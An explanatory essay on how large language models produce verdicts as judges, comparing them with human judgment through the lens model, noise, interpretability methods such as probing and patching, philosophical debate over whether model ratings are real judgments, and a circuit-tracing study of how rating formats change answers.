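# How large language models produce judgments, and how this compares with human reasoning

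## What judgment is and how a language model gives a verdict

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time computing which piece is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Besides writing text and assisting people, these models also serve as judges when they grade essays, rate the reliability of sources or answer questions about right and wrong. AI developers rely heavily on such verdicts. They use LLM judges, which are language models that score an answer or pick the better of two. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) describes how developers use these judges to compare systems and to generate preference data for training new ones. A bad verdict can therefore mislead people who read model rankings and also affect how the next model behaves.

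Comparing how people and language models judge requires terms from both psychology and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Psychologists have studied human judges for decades and have good terms for what they do. Interpretability has newer terms for what happens between a prompt and an answer.

### Assessing a case against a standard

In *Thinking and Deciding*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron describes judgment as evaluating possibilities in light of particular evidence and goals. By "goals" he means standards for evaluation rather than targets to reach. The same evidence can count for or against a possibility depending on the standard. For example, a car's weight counts in its favor if the buyer cares about safety, but against it if the buyer cares about mileage.

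As a working definition, judgment means assessing a case against a standard and reaching a verdict. The verdict is the judge's final answer, such as "true", "better", "wrong" or "4 out of 5".

Describing a case is different from judging it. Scriven (1999) argues in *The Nature of Evaluation Part I* that an evaluative conclusion usually needs both factual premises about the thing and value premises about what counts as good. For example, "This essay has 900 words and three spelling mistakes" states only facts, so concluding "This essay deserves a 4" also requires a premise about what makes an essay good. Scriven lists eight usual sources of value premises, including law, professional standards, ethics and scientific standards of truth. The inclusion of truth matters here because a verdict of "true" can look like a description. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" describes France,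 but someone who marks it "true" is assessing the sentence. Baron likewise counts estimating the probability of a belief as judgment.

Judging also differs from deciding, which Baron defines as choosing an action. A diner can judge one restaurant better but go to the other because it is nearer. When an LLM judge rates answer A above answer B, it gives a verdict, which other software may then act on by deleting answer B.

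The hardest distinction to draw is between judging a text and merely continuing it, since continuing text is mechanically all that a language model does. Suppose a prompt contains an essay followed by "Rating out of 5:". A model might print "4" without assessing the essay, because 4 is the most common number after those words. A minimal test is to change the essay and then the rubric. If someone swaps in a much worse essay, the rating should fall, and if someone replaces a rubric for style with one for accuracy, the rating should reflect accuracy instead. Philosophers disagree about what else a model's verdict would need to count as a judgment in the full sense.

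### The human judge as a lens

The psychologist Egon Brunswik gave the study of judgment its standard picture, the lens model. A judge usually cannot observe the thing in question and has to infer it from cues. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, illustrate this with a tourist in Manhattan who estimates the heights of skyscrapers from the number of floors and the heights of nearby buildings. Each cue has an ecological validity, which is how well it really tracks height, and a utilization, which is how much weight the tourist puts on it. The match between estimates and true heights is the tourist's achievement. In its simplest form the model is a weighted sum,

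J = b₀ + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + …,

where J is the judgment, each C is a cue and each b is a weight. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies this formula to organizations and language models alike, to see whether they weight the same cues in the same way.

Fitting one weighted sum to the judgments and another to the true values lets researchers split achievement into parts. Leaving out a small term for non-linear knowledge, the lens model equation is

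achievement = G × R_e × R_s.

G measures how well the judge's weights match the right ones, R_e measures how well the cues can predict the outcome, and R_s measures how consistently the judge applies the weights. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, explain the terms with a study in which pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the patients' actual survival (−.001). Thirteen business people who predicted the advertising sales of *Time* magazine did much better, with a correlation of .75.

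Because the terms are multiplied, one low value reduces achievement even when the others are high. A judge with nearly perfect weights (G = 0.9) and a fairly predictable task (R_e = 0.8), but only moderate consistency (R_s = 0.7), has an achievement of about 0.50. If the same judge applied the same weights with perfect consistency, it would be 0.72. This is why a formula fitted to a judge's own past verdicts can outperform the judge, though Kaufmann and colleagues report that earlier meta-analyses found only a slight gain on average.

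This kind of inconsistency is one form of what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call noise in their book *Noise*. They ask readers to press a stopwatch's lap button every ten seconds without looking. Bias is the gap between the average lap and ten seconds, and noise is the scatter of the laps around their average. If the laps are 9.3, 9.5, 9.6, 9.7 and 9.9 seconds, the average is 9.6, so the bias is −0.4, and the noise, measured as the standard deviation, is 0.2. The mean squared error (0.20) equals the squared bias (0.16) plus the squared noise (0.04).

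Noise can be large where the stakes are high. In an interview with the bank UBS, Kahneman cites an experiment in which 208 American federal judges chose a sentence for the same case. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by four years on average. This noise can be measured without knowing the right sentence, but measuring bias requires a right answer, or at least an agreed one.

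Yes-or-no verdicts require another distinction, which psychologists take from signal detection theory. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that sensitivity is a judge's ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, while the criterion is the judge's readiness to give one answer over the other. A teacher who passes nearly everyone has a lenient criterion but may still rank the essays correctly. If a judge ranks good essays below bad ones, a shift of criterion cannot be the cause, because the judge is counting evidence of quality as evidence against it.

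A known weakness of the lens model is that its equations describe which verdicts people reach but not how they reach them. Scholten and colleagues note that some psychologists doubt that people weigh and add up all the cues. Researchers can infer how human judges use cues only from their verdicts, but they can inspect a language model's internal states. Laubrock therefore uses two lenses in sequence. In the first, the language model encodes the text's cues in its internal state, and in the second, it turns that state into an answer. The model can fail at either lens, and telling those failures apart requires some knowledge of how it works internally.

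### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates them. The numbers a model computes along the way are its activations. *PatchLens* (2026), an attempt to explain interpretability to non-experts, describes the residual stream at a token position as the model's running state for that token.

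Each layer adds two things to the running state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update in a form equivalent to

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working side by side, and each head brings in its own selection of information from the current and earlier positions. The MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the state at each position separately. Because both parts add to the stream, something that an early layer writes can stay available to every later one.

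Attention lets a position draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. If a prompt contains an essay and then the question "How good is this essay, from 1 to 5?", the activations at the essay's tokens cannot depend on the question. Information about the essay has to move to later positions, and finally to the last position in the prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) calls the activation at this last token the unique state from which the model can produce the next token. Researchers who want to study how a verdict forms therefore often examine this activation.

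At the end, the unembedding step turns the last position's final state into a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_w),

with the sum running over all tokens w. If "Yes" scores 2, "No" scores 1 and everything else is negligible, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 73% and "No" 27%. Each run yields one token. To write more, the software appends that token to the input and runs the model again.

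Training sets the weights that determine all these computations. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In later stages, developers optimize it for human or AI preferences, for instance by teaching it to favor the better of two candidate answers. According to Laubrock, an influential view holds that post-training adds little knowledge and mostly teaches format and style. Even if that is right, post-training could change verdicts a good deal by changing how a model turns what it has encoded into an answer.

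### Three ways to get a verdict

The simplest way to get a verdict from a language model is to prompt it for a label or a score. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) defines a judgment task as one in which a model scores a candidate text for quality, preference or correctness, given the input that the text responds to. The model may be prompted to rate one answer or to compare two. Scriven's distinction between grading and ranking applies here, because ranking ten essays doesn't show whether any of them is good.

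A printed rating hides most of what the model has computed. Behind the single digit stands a probability for every rating on the scale, and Feldhus and colleagues summarize these probabilities by the expected rating,

EV = Σ r × P(r).

Suppose a model rating an essay assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10 to the ratings 1 to 5. If it is set to output its most probable token, it gives the essay a 3. The expected rating is 0.05 + 0.20 + 1.20 + 1.40 + 0.50 = 3.35. For a second essay, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.35, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. The expected rating is now 2.65, but the model still gives a 3, so the stated ratings don't show the clear difference between the two sets of probabilities.

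The verdict also depends on the software's settings. If the software samples from the probabilities instead of taking the most likely token, the first essay gets a 4 in about a third of runs, and the model looks noisy even though its internal computation is the same each time. The expected rating avoids this random variation, but it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. It also comes out as 3 both when all the probability is on 3 and when the probability is split evenly between 1 and 5.

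A reward model gives its verdict as a single number. Developers typically build one from a language model by replacing the scores for every token with one output r for a given question and answer, and they use it to train other models. The usual recipe fits the numbers to human choices between pairs of answers, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

A 2-point lead for A then corresponds to an 88% chance that a person would prefer A. With this method, only score differences between answers to the same question are meaningful. A score of 3.1 on its own is neither good nor bad, and there is no probability distribution over ratings.

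Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is known as a chain of thought. The reasoning becomes part of the input to every later run, so the final verdict depends on the case x and also on the particular reasoning c that the model happened to write. The overall probability of a verdict v is an average over everything the model might have written:

P(v | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(v | x, c).

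Each run samples only one chain of thought. A model can look nearly certain of a verdict after one chain and nearly certain of the opposite verdict after another. Users can sample several chains and take a majority vote, which reduces noise but does not remove any bias that the chains share.

### Four tools for looking inside

*PatchLens* sorts interpretability techniques into observational ones, which leave the activations unchanged, and interventional ones, which change them and measure the effect on the output. Probing is observational, while patching, ablation and steering are interventional.

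A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. For a yes-or-no property such as truth, it usually has the form

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the activation, w and b are what the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w picks out a direction, a line in the space of activations along which the property varies. If the probe succeeds on cases outside its training set, the information is there and a simple linear formula can recover it. Two checks guard against fooling oneself. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance, and the probe should still work once the researcher has controlled for surface cues such as length, since otherwise it may have learned only that long answers tend to win. A related method, the logit lens, needs no training. As *MicroLens* (2026)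 describes it, the researcher applies the model's own final steps to an intermediate state, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer.

Patching copies activations from one run into another. Feldhus and colleagues pair a clean prompt with a corrupted one that should get a different rating, and match the prompts token for token so that positions line up. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, replaces selected activations with those from the clean run, and lets the model finish. The share of the difference that comes back is

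recovery = (EV_patched − EV_corrupted) / (EV_clean − EV_corrupted).

When the expected rating is 4.2 for the clean prompt, 1.8 for the corrupted prompt and 3.6 after patching, recovery is 0.75, because patching restores 1.8 of the 2.4 points lost. A high value shows that the patched activations carry enough information to restore most of the lost rating.

Ablation removes something. The crude version sets a component's output to zero. A finer version erases a single direction u, scaled to length one:

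h′ = h − (h·u)u.

If removing part of a model changes its verdict, the verdict depended on that part. Feldhus and colleagues add the widely applicable caution that zeroing several MLPs in the middle of a network does damage whatever their function, so they compare each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size. An unchanged verdict does not prove that the removed part was irrelevant, because another part of the model may carry the same information.

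Steering pushes the activations along a direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αu,

with α setting the strength. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out that erasing a direction fits the same formula, with an α that depends on the activation itself. If pushing along a supposed "quality" direction raises the ratings, and pushing the other way lowers them, the direction influences the verdict. A very large α proves less, since it can force the model into states that no ordinary text would produce.

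### Decodable, influential, used

Showing that a model represents some information does not show that it based its verdict on that information, though reports of such experiments often conflate the two. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims. Information is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. It is influential if changing the activations changes the verdict, which patching, ablation and steering can establish. It is used if the model relied on it in reaching its own verdict.

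Suppose a probe can tell from the middle layers of a judge model whether an essay's argument is valid, so validity is decodable. A researcher then steers the model along the probe's direction and the rating rises from 3 to 4, so the direction is also influential. The model may still have given the original 3 because the essay was short. The experiment shows that changing the activations along this direction affects the later layers, but not that the direction affected the original rating.

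Later layers may also not use information that a probe finds easily. Conversely, as Mukherjee and Sitaram note, the verdict may depend on something encoded midway through the network that no linear probe can read at that point, even though the rest of the network can work with it. *PatchLens* treats a successful intervention as showing what a model uses. It is safer to infer only influence, as Mukherjee and Sitaram do. They claim that the information is decodable and influences the verdict in the judges they study, but leave open whether those judges use it.

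A similar gap appears in tests that don't use a model's activations. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) uses 500 scenarios to test whether models can identify a cue when asked and, separately, how much the cue changes their judgment. The models could identify cues that did not influence their verdicts to the same degree.

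## What would make a model's verdict a judgment

A model passes the minimal test for judging if its rating responds correctly to changes in the essay or rubric. Some researchers think that no result of this kind could show judgment, because of how language models produce text. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues this in detail. It accepts that models often give the same verdicts as people, but claims that the process that produces the models' verdicts is not a form of judgment.

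### Text generation as a random walk

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the vocabulary as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point is a token, and each link carries the probability of moving from one token to another. A model writes an answer by walking over this graph, and each step depends on the context c_t, which is everything written so far:

w_{t+1} ~ P(· | c_t).

Settings such as temperature make unlikely tokens more or less probable, but they don't add any constraint for truth. On this view, a model is working normally when it hallucinates (produces a fluent falsehood), and its answer is true when probable text happens to match the facts. Larger models estimate the probabilities better, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues think this improves fluency, not validity.

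The argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model samples its outputs from a conditional probability distribution.
2. Nothing in the sampling depends on truth or on any other norm.
3. A judgment has to depend on truth or on some other norm.
4. Therefore, a language model's outputs are not judgments.

The sceptic's argument does not depend on chance, since the sceptic would presumably deny that the output is a judgment even if the software always chose the most probable token. An argument about sampling also does not apply to reward models, because they output a score without sampling.

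The graph also leaves out most of what a model does. If every link had a fixed weight, the next token would depend only on the current one, but a language model's probabilities depend on the whole context, so the weights change at every step. One could restore fixed weights by giving each possible context its own point. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ contexts of twenty tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no computer could store a weight for each. The network has to compute the probabilities afresh for every new context, and the dispute is about that computation.

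A model's verdicts can depend on truth through the probabilities they are sampled from, which is the main objection to the claim that nothing in the sampling depends on truth. Suppose a meteorologist works out from pressure charts that there is a 70% chance of rain, puts seven red balls and three white ones in an urn, and announces rain if a blind draw comes up red. Although the draw is random, the announcement still depends on the weather because the charts determined the number of red balls. In the same way, if a model gives the token "true" a probability of 0.95 after true claims and 0.05 after false ones, its verdicts depend heavily on truth, with some noise added by sampling.

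So the sceptic needs the stronger claim that nothing in the computation of the probabilities depends on truth. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make this claim when they write that models track patterns of co-occurrence and not truth conditions. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi states that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place". They may be right, but this is a claim about the inside of the network, and it doesn't follow from a description of how the model outputs tokens. Probing experiments on true and false statements are directly relevant to it.

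Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call it a philosophical mistake to conclude that a model cannot track truth because pretraining rewards it only for predicting text. The mistake is to infer how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Natural selection favored reproductive success, and humans still track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, cites a language model that researchers trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. A probe recovered the state of the board from the model's activations, although the training data contained no boards. This is a clear case of next-token training producing an internal record of the situation behind the text. However, the result shows only that the board is decodable, and a board position is much narrower than truth in general.

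The remaining premise is that judgment has to depend on a norm. On a weak reading, the verdict must vary with whether the case meets the norm. This is surely necessary but surely not sufficient, since a thermometer's reading varies with the temperature and a thermometer doesn't judge. On a strong reading, the judge must recognize the norm as a norm and be able to revise a verdict in light of it. Gilestro, a critic of the sceptics, counts this among their better objections and regards it as unsettled. But on the strong reading, the premises about sampling add nothing to the argument. The sceptic would have to show directly that models lack this relation to norms, and could make the same case against a machine that didn't sample.

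### The seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also have a longer argument, which compares human and machine judgment at seven stages and finds a "fault line" at each.

| Fault line | The claimed difference | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | People start from perception and social contact, models from text | Cases that turn on tone, gesture or setting |
| Parsing | People perceive a situation, models cut a string into tokens | Whether later layers recover what the tokens split |
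| Experience | People use remembered events and intuitive physics and psychology, models use word statistics | Physical and social situations unlike those in the training text |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals direct human thought, models have none of their own | No agreed test |
| Causality | People reason with causal models, models rely on correlations | Cases where the usual correlation breaks |
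| Metacognition | People notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment, models must always answer | Whether confidence tracks errors, and whether a model declines unanswerable cases |
| Value | Human judgments express commitments and carry stakes, model verdicts are predictions | Consistency across cases for commitment, no agreed test for stakes |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues pair the stages of human and model judgment in a way that favors the sceptic. For parsing, they compare human perception of a whole scene with tokenization, and give the example of "therapist" splitting into "the rapist". But tokenization is only a model's first step, closer to light reaching the retina than to seeing. Whatever parsing a model does happens in later layers, where attention combines the pieces. They pair those layers with human emotion and motivation, a comparison that was bound to go against the model.

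The claim that models lack metacognition entirely is too strong. A model must always produce a token, but that token can begin the sentence "I can't tell from this." Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer that such sentences are linguistic constructions and not signals of internal confidence. That could vary between models, and experimenters can test it by checking whether a model makes more errors when it expresses doubt. Gilestro cites work from 2022 in which models predicted with reasonable calibration whether their own answers were correct, which is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of metacognition.

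The differences in motivation and value are easier to defend. A model that gives an essay the wrong grade doesn't lose its job or worry about the mistake. But it is less clear that judging requires a personal stake. Courts disqualify judges with a personal stake in a case because a stake in the outcome tends to make judgment worse. The sceptic must mean a stake in *getting it right*, which Brian Cantwell Smith also thought machines lacked.

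### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the resulting condition epistemia, in which plausible language replaces evaluation and a user gets an answer and a feeling of knowing without anyone having made a judgment. They add that people are easily misled this way because they treat fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy. In a classic mock-trial study, for example, jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible and more expert.

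The meaning of "epistemia" has shifted since the term first appeared. Loru, Nudo, Di Marco and colleagues (2025) define it in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* as "the illusion of knowledge that emerges when surface plausibility replaces verification". *Epistemological Fault Lines* describes it as a structural feature of generative systems in use, which no amount of accuracy would remove. The Scientific American article calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models".

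These are different claims, and evidence for one isn't evidence for another. People may well accept a model's answer because it reads smoothly. That would be a mistake even if the model had evaluated the answer carefully, just as a juror is wrong to trust a witness for sounding confident even if the witness is right. So epistemia could be a flaw in readers even if models do judge. Describing it as a flaw in the architecture assumes that models don't judge, so it can't be used as evidence that they don't.

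The structural version has a further tension. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call for tests of process: whether a system handles uncertainty well, whether its conclusions follow interventions instead of surface associations, whether it copes when familiar correlations break, and whether it abstains when it should. These are good tests, but they also hold that epistemia persists when outputs are accurate and calibrated, because it comes from the architecture. If the architecture already determines that a model has epistemia, it is unclear what passing the tests would change.

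### Reckoning and judgment

*Reckoning and Judgment*, a 2019 talk by the philosopher and computer scientist Smith, distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculative rationality at which computers excel. Judgment is dispassionate, deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to its situation. Smith, speaking before chatbots became common, expected AI to produce world-changing reckoning systems but saw nothing in the field that approached judgment.

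Smith thinks the missing element is a relation to the world in which a judge distinguishes the world from its own representation of it, and defers to the world when the two conflict. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes his further demand that a system "must care about the difference" between right and wrong. The system also needs a sense of itself as a knower. Mitchell thinks these requirements still rule out current language models, because they can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake.

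Smith's account is too demanding as a test of whether a given verdict is a judgment, though it captures something that matters when people decide whom to trust with a prison sentence or a diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), a review essay, calls the conception highly idealized and finds its implications for the use of AI less clear than Smith suggests. A distracted examiner grading a ninetieth essay late at night falls well short of the ideal, but the grade is still a judgment in the ordinary sense, and the student can appeal it as one.

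Caring is also hard to observe in a machine. A model's statement that it cares about grading fairly is poor evidence that it does, because its training text contains many such statements. Smith may be right that nothing matters to these systems, but no experiment on essay grading will settle the question.

### Behavior and the charge of a double standard

On other views, behavior is the basis for attributing mental states. Decision theorists reconstruct a person's beliefs from the person's choices. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that interpreters must start by assuming that most of a speaker's beliefs are true, or they could not understand the speaker at all. By analogy, a model is judging essays if it grades a wide enough range of them as a good examiner would.

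Herrmann and Levinstein think the usual behavioral methods work badly for language models, and their example is instructive. Economists can pay people for honest forecasts with the Brier score. Someone who announces a probability x that a claim is true receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person whose real probability is p then expects to earn

p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²),

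which is highest when x = p. With p = 0.7, an honest report earns 79 cents on average, while announcing certainty earns 70. The method works only on someone who wants the money. A model cannot receive any, and it's unclear that it would care if it could. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal states far more freely than a person's, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look there.

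Gilestro, a neurobiologist, complains instead that sceptics hold machines to standards they would never apply to people. In the "mimicry trap", someone convinced that a certain kind of being cannot have some capacity sees evidence that it does, and reclassifies the evidence as imitation. Gilestro's example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in Boston. In 1772 eighteen prominent citizens examined her to establish whether she had written her own poems. They attested that she had, but Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro compares only the form of the arguments, not the moral situations.

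Gilestro offers seven diagnostic questions for a sceptic's position and treats a bad answer to any of three as decisive. Those three are whether any evidence would change the sceptic's mind, whether the sceptic posits a missing quality that nobody could observe, and whether the conclusion follows from what the system is, whatever it does. The other four are whether the sceptic would apply the same standard to humans, has raised the standard once systems met it, objects only to the mechanism, or treats learning from data as disqualifying. A bad answer to just one of these four may be reasonable.

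Bayes' rule shows why an unobservable quality is a problem. Let E be "real judgment", and let D be all the evidence from a model's behavior and its internal workings. Then

P(E | D) / P(not E | D) = [P(D | E) / P(D | not E)] × [P(E) / P(not E)].

If the evidence would look the same with or without E, the first bracket on the right equals 1 and the sceptic's odds don't change. Anyone who wants evidence to count has to name an observation that real judgment makes more likely.

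The charge is justified for part of the fault-lines argument, because a condition that persists through every improvement in accuracy and calibration is hard to refute. Gilestro also objects that Loru and colleagues described the models' news-credibility ratings as an illusion of knowledge, although the models agreed with experts far more closely than the human participants did. This objection is weaker, because a model could match the experts by recalling what its training text contained about each outlet. It is fair to ask whether the models did this, provided one also asks whether the people relied on reputation.

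Even if Gilestro's paper is entirely correct, it would not establish that models judge. It defends functional intelligence, the ability to reach goals flexibly in varied environments, and leaves open whether models understand. It also makes its strongest claims about systems with tools, memory and feedback, and very few about base models.

### Standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

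Accuracy means that what a probe decodes is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It can't be tested on contested matters such as free will, because nobody can score the result. Even on settled facts, accuracy doesn't show that the probe detects truth, because the true statements are also the ones that are widely accepted and easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein report a probe for truth that did well until the test sentences included negations.

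Coherence means that the decoded beliefs fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets a high value, "Paris is not in France" should get a low one, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its value. Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still sum to one. Coherence alone is a weak test, because values that track what most Westerners believe can be much as coherent as values that track what is true.

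Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use means that the representation can be decoded and also helps determine the model's output.

These are standards for belief, so they fit verdicts of "true" and "false" best. A verdict such as "4 out of 5" often has no right answer to check against, so accuracy has to be tested on pairs where one is clearly better, such as an essay and a copy with its paragraphs scrambled. Coherence would require that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that it picks B when asked which of A and B is worse. Someone can hold a belief for years without using it, but a judgment applies a standard to a case, so the model also needs to represent how well the essay meets the rubric, not just facts about the essay.

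### Three difficult cases

A lookup table that lists every essay from one exam session with its correct grade would give perfect verdicts. Under a purely behavioral standard, those verdicts would count as judgments as long as nobody submits anything new. If a student adds a paragraph, the table has no entry for the revised essay. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table large enough to cover every possible conversation, and Gilestro replies that it would be larger than the observable universe. Even if such a table existed, its grades would record the judgments of whoever filled it in.

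Language models cannot work entirely as lookup tables. Gilestro notes that Llama 3.1 70B, a model with downloadable weights, takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text is at least 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. But models do memorize particular passages and benchmark questions. The same model might recite a memorized verdict on a famous essay yet assess one written yesterday, which is why new cases matter so much in these experiments.

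A model that encodes whether an essay's argument is valid but rates the essay by its length has not judged validity. Neither has a teacher who spots a fallacy but grades by page count. A probe for validity could be accurate, coherent and uniform, but the representation still fails on use because the rating does not depend on it. Behavior alone cannot distinguish this model from one that never encoded validity. The difference matters for repair, because fixing the first model only requires connecting what it already encodes to its answer.

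Finally, an experienced editor reliably picks the better of two manuscripts but gives reasons that don't match her choices. Most people would say that she judges well and explains badly. The gap between response and explanation can be extreme. Gilestro describes experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When the right hemisphere saw the word "walk", a patient got up and walked. The left hemisphere, which controls speech and had not seen the word, gave the explanation "I wanted to get a drink".

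If the editor is making a judgment, then a person can judge without stating her true reasons, and a model's false explanation of a verdict doesn't show that the verdict wasn't a judgment. We can still expect the editor's verdict to respond to reasons. If someone points out that a chapter is plagiarized, she should change her mind.

### Conditions that experiments can test

The conditions below combine Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the process tests that Quattrociocchi and colleagues propose, and the lessons of the three cases. They leave out caring and stakes, which have no agreed measure, so a model could meet every condition and still not judge in Smith's sense. The conditions apply equally to people, who also meet them only in part, though the one on internal states is far harder to check in a brain.

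1. The verdict changes in the right direction when the case comes to meet the standard better or worse, including in cases the model has not seen before.
2. The verdict follows the standard when the standard changes and the case stays the same.
3. Surface cues such as length, position and claimed authorship make little difference.
4. Verdicts cohere when someone rewords the question, negates it or reverses the order of the options.
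5. The model has an internal representation of how well the case meets the standard, researchers can decode it in the same way across subjects, and the model uses it in reaching its own verdict.
6. Confidence is lower where errors are more common, and the model withholds a verdict when the case lacks the information it needs.
7. Relevant new evidence changes the verdict, and mere insistence from the user does not.

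## How a model computes a rating and turns it into an answer

A language model's rating of how similar two sentences are can be inconsistent with its yes-or-no answer about whether they are similar. Feldhus and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with downloadable weights, two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

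These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a judge who says "Yes" only to pairs worth a 4 or more would give both. The two formats would then differ only in their criterion. But the dataset's human ratings put matched pairs like this one at 4 or above, so the model's rating was too low and its "No" was wrong.

Broader tests also find that the form of the question affects the rating. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) found that models' ratings on a 5-point numerical scale agreed better with their ratings on a 10-point numerical scale than with those on a 5-point scale that used labels such as "Strongly Agree". *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models agree with people best on a scale from 0 to 5, but *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that no range was reliably best across judges and datasets.

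All of these studies compare outputs, so they can't show whether a new format changes the model's assessment of a case or only how the model turns that assessment into an answer. To find out, Feldhus and colleagues traced how five models compute ratings internally.

### Tracing a rating

The models were Gemma-3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Each gave ratings from 1 to 5 on five tasks: how grammatical a sentence is, whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (inference), how similar two sentences are, how helpful a chatbot's response is, and how positive a review is (sentiment). Every prompt ended in "Rating:", and the next token was the model's rating, so the models wrote no chain of thought.

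The clean and corrupted prompts in each pair differed only in the case being judged, for example a five-star or a one-star review, so any difference between their activations must come from the case. The researchers treated the model as a network of attention heads and MLPs joined by edges, where an edge is the contribution of one component's output to a later component's input. For the grammar task, Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges, far too many to patch one at a time.

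Instead, they estimated the effect of each edge. For an edge from a sender S to a receiver R,

score(S → R) = (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R,

where ∇R is the gradient, the rate at which the expected rating changes as the receiver's input changes. Suppose an edge carries two numbers, which differ between the runs by 0.5 and −0.4, and the gradients are 2 and 1. The score is 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, so restoring this edge should raise the expected rating by about 0.6 points. A single backward pass, the same computation that developers use in training, gives the gradients for all receivers at once. For edges between token positions, the score also includes the attention weight. In half the pairs the clean prompt deserves the lower rating, and there the researchers flip the sign so that the scores don't cancel out.

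The scores are approximate because gradients describe small changes, and swapping a good case for a bad one is a large change. A cruder approximation uses only a component's direct effect on the output. Mukherjee and Sitaram checked this method in 41 judges and found that its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking from knocking components out.

Feldhus and colleagues therefore tested their edges by real patching, starting with the highest-scoring ones. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the rating gap. Gemma-3-12B needed 25 edges to recover 96% of the gap on inference, and Gemma-3-27B needed only five to recover all of it on helpfulness. Random edges recovered almost nothing. The four exceptions were Gemma-3-12B on helpfulness and sentiment, where recovery stayed near zero, and Llama-3.1-8B on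 inference and sentiment, where it was slow or partial.

The experiment shows that the difference between a good case and a bad one reaches the rating through five edges. Five edges can't evaluate a chatbot's response, so the evaluation may happen elsewhere in the model. Each value copied from the clean run results from everything the model computed up to that point, which means a late edge can carry a finished assessment that many other components worked out.

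### A shared evaluator and separate formatters

To separate evaluation from answer format, Feldhus and colleagues traced each task a second time with a question that called for a label, such as "Is this sentence grammatically acceptable?" They call whatever the two circuits share the latent evaluator, and whatever belongs to only one of them a task formatter:

latent evaluator = C_rating ∩ C_label

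rating formatter = C_rating \ C_label

On this account, the evaluator in the middle-to-late layers computes how good the case is, and the formatters turn the result into "4" or "Yes". The two answers about the boy and the lake would then come from the same assessment, converted by two unreliable formatters.

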